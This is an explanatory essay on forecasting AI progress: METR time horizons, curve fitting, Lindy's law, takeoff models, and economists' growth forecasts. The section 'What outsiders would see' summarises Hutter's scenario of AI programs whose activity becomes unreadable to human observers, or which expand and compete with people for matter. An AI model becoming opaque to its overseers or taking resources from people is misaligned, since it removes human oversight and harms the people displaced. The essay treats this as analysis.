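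Later measurements support his view. In late 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, its highest published figure at that point, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The models in the Wharton fit therefore all had shorter horizons. Because a logistic's ceiling is twice its level at the midpoint, the fitted ceiling must have been below ten hours. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The recent trend implied about one doubling since Opus 4.5, which would have brought the horizon to less than ten hours.

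The method helps explain the miss. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR works with the horizon's logarithm. An error of half an hour on a recent model therefore counted far more than missing an early model's horizon by a factor of ten, and the last few models largely determined where the curve bent. The logistic had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR wasn't trying to minimise that error.

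The paper's more interesting model, to which Alexander's criticism doesn't apply, multiplies two S-curves together. The curve for the basic language model has its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning has its midpoint in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one passes its midpoint, and then levels off. Steady progress could come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and would end when no new one arrived. They leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough is coming.

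This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier measurements could not distinguish the two. By then METR had stopped adding points to its chart. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it added the last one, for Claude Mythos, in May. The longest tasks had become too easy, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Other evidence, such as METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, counts against a plateau, though it is based on a different measure. A later version of the Wharton paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps the original conclusion.

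The scenario *AI 2027* claims instead that the same time horizons are growing superexponentially towards a singularity. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that claim not well supported so far. People have therefore fitted an S-curve, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity to data from much the same few AI models.

An extra hour of task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A system can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but a trend in hours can speed up or slow down because of the tasks in the test, even if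 the pace of research doesn't change.

### How long to expect a trend to last

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. An engineer who understands ramjets can work out their top speed, but this is harder with AI because researchers don't fully know why adding computing power improves it. Knowing the field well isn't always enough, either. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reviews forecasts made on 14 January 2026 for the whole year. Within about two months, those for software engineering already seemed much too low.

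Alexander recommends Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend. Under this law, a trend should last about as long again as it already has. His example is a visitor arriving at a geyser. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the visitor to have arrived in the final hour before the next one.

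Under this rule, a trend that has lasted t years has a probability of t/(t + s) of lasting at least s more. Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, so it was seven years old in May 2026. The rule then gave it a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. The median is another seven years, but the range is very wide, with a 10% chance that the trend ends within about nine months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than another 63 years.

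The 22% also depends on what counts as the trend. In Tadepalli's figures, the doubling time was 196 days over 2019–2025 but 131 days from 2023 on, so the growth rate had already changed once. If the trend began in 2023, the chance of its ending within two years rises to 38%. If it began with the first reasoning model, in September 2024, the chance is 55%. Lindy's law can't be used to determine which start date is right, or whether the trend will end in a slowdown or an acceleration.

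Sandberg and colleagues discuss a closely related rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, which assumes that we are observing something at a random moment in its lifetime. They warn against using the rule to guess a ceiling, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top and is least likely to be found halfway up. They accept it, with caution, for guessing the date of the turning point when the starting date is known. One reason for caution is that people don't look at trends at random moments. They are interested in AI because it is progressing unusually fast, and that could be when a trend is about to run short of money or electricity.

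Alexander offers Lindy's law only as a default for people who refuse to model AI progress. It is useful in that role because someone who is sure that AI will stall within two years needs a better reason than the fact that all exponentials end. But the rule assumes complete ignorance, and few people are that ignorant. For example, an earlier calculation showed that investment in AI hardware can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for much more than a decade unless the economy also grows enormously.

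### Predicting what smarter minds would do

Even if we knew when such a change would come, we would not know what kind of change to expect. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "technological singularity", argued in 1993 that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would leave us unable to predict the future. We usually predict other people by imagining what we would do in their place, and that method fails for a mind with ideas we couldn't have had. Vinge did predict the timing, however, and expected the means to create such intelligence within thirty years.

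His claim is strongest for particular inventions and decisions. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, someone who knew a very intelligent machine's goal could expect it to succeed more often than people do. The laws of physics also limit every kind of mind, but those limits are so distant that very different civilizations could exist within them.

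Forecasters don't always mean the same event, either. The table lists the nine meanings of "technological singularity" that Sandberg collected. Vinge's own essay mixes several of them.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
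| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Somebody creates an intelligence greater than any human's |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows anyone to predict the future |
| Phase transition | Society takes on a new form of organisation, perhaps without humans |
| Complexity disaster | A more connected world brings growing gains and growing instability, until a crisis |
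| Inflection point | Growth on an S-curve passes its midpoint and starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite at a definite date |

Several of these kinds of singularity could happen without the others. Accelerating change in the weakest sense, exponential growth, has been going on for two centuries. A superintelligence could emerge from steady progress without a feedback loop. Sandberg cites Modis as a proponent of the inflection-point meaning, but when Modis claims there will be no singularity, he means Kurzweil's accelerating kind. Two people who both predict a singularity in 2045 may therefore expect very different things to follow.

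### What outsiders would see

Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that an intelligence explosion might not look like one to the people living through it. He imagines a society of intelligent programs running on ever faster computers, with ordinary humans watching from outside. What the humans see depends on how the computers grow.

Hutter describes an "inward explosion" in which a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers. Human observers might at first record what the programs do and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later they could measure only coarse properties of the machines, such as their temperature. The programs would have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that the observers would still connect what they saw with intelligence; it might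 seem like an interesting physical phenomenon, much like a black hole seen from a safe distance.

In an outward explosion, the computers take up more and more matter without improving. People would certainly notice this, because they would be competing for resources with something more capable than they are. Hutter thinks people could only flee, and not for long, because only the speed of light would limit the expansion.

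His picture of an inward explosion assumes that the programs have little to do with people. Today's AI systems do most of their work for customers, who can see when that work improves. The picture fits better if most AI systems mainly work for other AI systems, for instance on research inside a company. Outsiders could then measure the electricity going in and the heat coming out. Using Landauer's bound, they could calculate from the heat the maximum number of bits the machines might be erasing, but they could not tell what the machines were working on.

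### Tests and problems that fell within months

Tests of AI usually have a known ceiling of 100%, but it is still hard to forecast when models will approach it. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that places the player in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the leading AI models scored below 1% when the test came out in March. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Even without the adapted setup, the best score rose from below 1% to at least 79% in eight months.

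Steady improvement in ability can produce a jump like this. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. If the error rate per step halved every four months, the success rate would rise from 0.6% to 37% in about nine months. Ge and colleagues mention a related result by Sinha and colleagues (2025), who showed that ever smaller gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish.

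In mathematics the change was just as abrupt. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which djbinder posted on LessWrong in early December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. By its count, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 over the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. That pace would soon exhaust the list, but mathematicians can always pose new problems, so the length of the list doesn't limit mathematics.

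Someone with a perfect forecast of the trend in general AI capability would still have had trouble predicting these two events, because they would also have needed to know how hard the remaining problems were for AI. Nobody could measure that until AI began to solve them.

### Abrupt change without an explosion

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks AI's progress in mathematics suggests that the debate about an intelligence explosion may matter less than people think. He writes that in three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had solved, and nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. If ordinary progress can do that, he sees no obvious way to distinguish an explosion from what is already happening, and no clear reason why an explosion would be more dangerous.

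Smith argues that technologies have thresholds of usefulness. Until a machine is good enough to be worth buying, improving it barely affects the economy. Once it passes that point, firms adopt it quickly, and productivity in that line of work rises sharply and soon levels off. Smith cites studies that found this pattern when factories adopted electricity and, later, computer-controlled machines. He calls such episodes "little local Singularities" and doubts economic models in which smoothly improving AI produces smoothly rising output.

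Sandberg describes a similar effect for intelligence, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below the human level. People notice differences between human minds much more readily than differences among minds far below their own. The machines would therefore seem to make no progress for a long time, then appear to leap ahead as they passed through the narrow human range and beyond it, even though their rate of improvement had not changed.

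Thresholds make individual industries harder to predict, but the whole economy changes abruptly only if many industries cross their thresholds at about the same time. If they cross in different decades, the jumps average out into fairly smooth growth, as happened with electricity.

That is more likely with AI than with electric motors, because one new model can serve thousands of occupations on the day it comes out. But AI is still much better at some kinds of work than at others. METR (2026) found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If both horizons doubled every 131 days, screen-based work would trail software by about two to two and a half years. Physical work also lags. METR put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

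## How forecasters keep the speed of change apart from its final limit

Because AI is so much better at some kinds of work than at others, a forecaster first has to say exactly what the forecast is about. Software efficiency, the share of work that machines can do, and national output may grow at different speeds, and each has its own ceiling. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, ask in one section whether AI progress will accelerate and in another how far it could go before it hits physical limits. Other careful forecasters work in a similar way, roughly in these steps:

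1. Choose a quantity that someone can measure.
2. Estimate its headroom.
3. Choose a growth law, meaning a rule for how the growth rate changes as the quantity grows.
4. Limit the rate, for example by setting a shortest possible generation time.
5. Add the likely bottlenecks.
6. Repeat the calculation with many different inputs, and report one range of results for the speed and another for the final level.

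Hardly any model includes all six steps. Most only partly complete the last one, because they report probabilities for dates or speeds but treat the final level as an input.

### A simulated software explosion

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model software progress from the moment AI takes over all research on AI software. They draw three inputs at random: the initial speed-up in software progress, the returns to research (ρ), and how far software can still improve. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from both software and computing power, although all the gains in the simulation come from software.

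A simplified version shows what each input does. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year and AI makes this eight times faster. Suppose ρ starts at 1.2, software can improve by at most 11 orders of magnitude, and ρ falls steadily to zero as software nears that limit. Software then gains 4.3 orders of magnitude in the first year. Effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year, so this gain equals a little over four years of recent progress. The table changes one input at a time.

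| Input | Low value | Gain in the first year, in orders of magnitude | High value | Gain in the first year, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2× | 1.1 | 32× | 6.1 |
| Returns to research, ρ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Headroom | 6 | 3.1 | 16 | 5.3 |

Headroom affects the speed least. Raising it from 6 orders of magnitude to 16 makes the final level ten billion times higher but adds only about two orders of magnitude to the first year's gain. The returns to research affect the speed most, although the gain of 10.8 is unrealistic because the calculation sets no minimum generation time.

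The limit on how far software can improve matters more for the most extreme outcomes than for the typical speed of progress. If software can improve by only six orders of magnitude, ten years of progress can't happen in one year, however fast the research goes. A forecaster who sets the limit too low will therefore get the typical speed roughly right but underestimate the chance of extremely fast progress.

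Davidson accepts a criticism of this kind in a comment on the post. He estimated the limit by interviewing people about how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency, and he calls the results "especially speculative". He agrees that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

### The AI Futures Model

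*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The model's first stage ends with an "automated coder", AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. In the third, AI improves itself until it levels off at the "limits of intelligence".

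The modellers say that the ceiling slows progress somewhat but usually doesn't change the time to superintelligence very much. This is probably because of how they define superintelligence. The gap between it and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, and AI could reach that level while still far below the ceiling.

The growth law has a much larger effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, prefers a superexponential curve for METR's time horizons. With his settings the automated coder arrives in 2029, or in 2034 if the curve is exponential. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because changing just one of its 33 parameters, the one that makes the curve superexponential, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

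The model also gives separate probabilities for the speed of the later stages. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, another modeller, improvements in research taste alone would not cause an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter. Growing computing power also speeds up progress, and the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year. Lifland raises this to 30%. He also raises the chance of making this transition in under three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

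*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) limited the rate of change by including the time it takes to retrain a model after somebody finds a better algorithm, which earlier versions had ignored. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about generation times would suggest. Brendan Halstead, a third modeller, also adjusted the results by hand. He gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, to allow for slow steps that the model might have missed. He also gave most simulations a maximum of two, five or ten years for the same interval, to allow for automated chip-making.

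One ceiling in the updated model does affect the date. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve, and if that curve levelled off at exactly 100%, AI would approach full automation of coding but never reach it. The modellers consider this unrealistic and let the curve level off above 100%, so that it crosses 100% on a definite date. Going from half the tasks to all of them takes nearly twice as long if the curve levels off at 101% as it does if the curve levels off at 110%.

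### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, has a similar ceiling. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE first estimates how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI, based on comparisons with the brain. It then estimates how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of research tasks to AI that can do 100%. With GATE's median settings, AI reaches human level in 2034.

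The distance to this ceiling affects how fast the change happens. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the gap is two orders of magnitude, AI goes from doing a fifth of the tasks to all of them in two years. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, it takes six years, or less if AI speeds up the research along the way. But the ceiling applies only to automation, and output could keep growing for a long time after AI reaches it. GATE doesn't claim to model that later period well.

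### A century in a decade

A forecaster can also describe the speed of change without estimating its final level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks whether a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. The question requires only that the limit be at least a century of ordinary progress away. That decade would be just as difficult for governments whether progress then stopped or continued for many more orders of magnitude.

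MacAskill and Moorhouse chose this measure because they are interested in what happens on the way. They reject the view that everything depends on whether people align superintelligent AI, which could then solve all the other problems. New weapons might arrive before such AI exists to help, and some chances to set rules, such as rules on who owns resources in space, might disappear early.

The measure is rather vague because technological progress has no agreed unit. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, is a rough substitute. In the United States it has recently grown by about 1% a year. At that rate it would rise 2.7-fold in a century, and the same rise in a decade would require growth of about 10.5% a year.

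### What economists and other forecasters expect

Hardly any economists expect anything close to that. The most detailed recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and asked for the average annual growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years leading up to 2030 and the five years leading up to 2050.

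Respondents first gave an overall growth forecast, then forecast growth assuming that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person, but respondents were told that regulation and other obstacles could still delay its use. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows the median forecasts.

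| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast is higher than most official ones, which are around 2% for the next few years. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for productivity growth in 2045–2049 is 2.5% a year. That is about two and a half times the recent rate, but a century of progress in a decade would require ten times the recent rate. They were much less sure about this scenario. The median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in 2045–2049 would be below 1.0% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7.0%.

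Karger and colleagues also tested whether the experts disagreed because they expected different AI capabilities or because they expected different economic effects from the same capabilities. They found that differences over economic effects explained most of the disagreement about the long run. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore do little to settle the argument about growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarises the economists' written reasons, which are nearly all about the rate of change. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Slow construction, ageing populations and trade wars may also hold growth back. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs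 to outweigh all this. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, since nobody knows whether it would include economic activity in space.

These results call for some caution because only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, and the survey closed before AI solved most of the famous mathematical problems it solved in 2026. The questions also cover only two five-year periods. Suppose the economy grew by 20% a year from 2032 to 2042, became six times as large, and then returned to 2% growth. A forecaster who expected this would answer 2% for 2045–2049, the same as someone who expected nothing unusual. Probably few respondents had such a burst in mind, but a low forecast for 2050 doesn't by itself rule out a fast transition before then.

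Wording matters even more in surveys about AI. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines to outperform people at every task, but 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the leading case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Invention can be quick, but the other two steps depend on how fast companies reorganise, workers learn and regulators become satisfied that a product is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades. Similarly, factories gained little when they first installed electric motors, and the large gains came only after owners redesigned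 whole factories around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant here. Genewein and colleagues describe the normal-technology view as expecting effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, arriving slowly enough for societies to adapt. The claim about speed doesn't depend on a low final limit, so someone could accept every estimate of headroom in the previous sections and still agree with it.

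Recent adoption figures give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Because those firms used it for only some of their work, Korinek and colleagues assume people were using AI for about a tenth of the work it could help with.

The argument is weakest for AI research. An AI company that invents a better model can start using it the same day, without persuading customers or regulators, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this has already made progress faster. Falling prices may also speed up adoption elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of five to thirteen each year. They think this could turn today's AI abilities into a cheap commodity even if the best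 models stopped improving. But a lower price doesn't do much to help a hospital decide who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

### Three speeds under one ceiling

In a September 2026 paper published through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, Korinek and colleagues turn the disagreement about adoption into three scenarios for the United States. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and have the same ceiling, at which AI helps with or takes over all cognitive work (62% of all work). The scenarios differ in how much AI can do by 2030, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, and how disruptive it is for workers.

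| Scenario | Share of all work done with AI in 2030 | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Year in which AI reaches half its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | about 2040 |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | about 2032 |
| Extreme | 30% | 32% higher | about 2030 |

The last column continues the curves beyond 2030, which the paper doesn't do. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in 2030. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% that year.

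Korinek and colleagues first choose the 2030 values for AI's share of work and then draw an S-curve through them, so a different ceiling would change the path before and after 2030 but not the 2030 values. Past data can't show which of the three scenarios is right, because they are almost identical until mid-2026 and most of the difference between them appears after 2027.

The extreme scenario is also cautious in some ways. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and the model can't produce an explosion driven by AI research. Even so, the scenario's 15% growth is more than four times the 3.5% that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected by 2045–2049, after AI had surpassed people at most physical tasks as well. The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about adoption and bottlenecks. Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 people will use AI for 60% of the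 work it can help with, while many of the economists expected adoption to take decades.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, but they did survey the public. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when AI would do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, and how much time it would save. With the median answers as inputs, the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario, with output 8% higher by 2030. Opinions varied widely, with 39% expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40% saying it never would.

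### What forecasters measure and what they guess

Korinek and colleagues' model takes its starting point from data, but its 2030 values are assumptions. Other models also combine data with assumptions. The AI Futures modellers say that only some of their parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Davidson and Houlden could estimate ρ from past research, but had to ask people for their opinions about the limit.

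Even measured inputs can be very uncertain. One example is the speed-up that AI gives programmers, which the AI Futures team uses in its newest method. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive when they were 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

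But he had several estimates of the present speed-up to choose from. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which would make the wait only 13 months. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of as little as 1.04 times, which would make the wait nearly four years, though METR thought its figure was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The forecast therefore ranges from 2027 to 2030 depending on the present speed-up, which researchers can, in principle, measure today.

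New evidence and better models also move the dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Before that, improvements to the model had made the forecast three to five years later, a bigger change than any new data had caused. One correction was to account for diminishing returns to software research, which the old model had ignored. Since mid-2026 the team's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a government that slowed AI down would not prove them wrong.

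### Confusing the speed with the limit

Extending a fitted growth curve without a ceiling can produce implausible forecasts, as AI companies' revenue shows. In late 2025 the leading companies together earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calculates that at that rate revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A year later it would be $410 trillion.

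The AI Futures team gives this method only a little weight and points out that every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off. The early part of the revenue curve is more useful than the late part. Revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2028, when it would still be only about 1% of world output and the final limit would hardly matter, though slower sales or a shortage of chips could delay this. At $100 trillion, the forecast depends almost entirely on how fast the rest of the economy can grow.

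The opposite mistake is to treat a final limit as a forecast of how fast change will come. Someone who read that AI could eventually help with 62% of all work, and took this as a prediction for 2030, would overestimate the share by a factor of two in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and by a factor of 15 in their modest one.

Kokotajlo's preference for a superexponential curve rests partly on a subtler version of this inference. He and his colleagues argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so METR's time horizon must become infinite at some date, which an exponential never does. The argument is valid if the premise is true, but it doesn't establish when the curve has to start bending upwards, which could be in 2027 or in 2045. The modellers also have to guess how sharp the bend is, and METR found that changing this guess could move the predicted arrival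 of the automated coder by 21 years. By mid-2026 the modellers had come to see this as a serious weakness, which is one reason they now give the most weight to the speed-up in programming.
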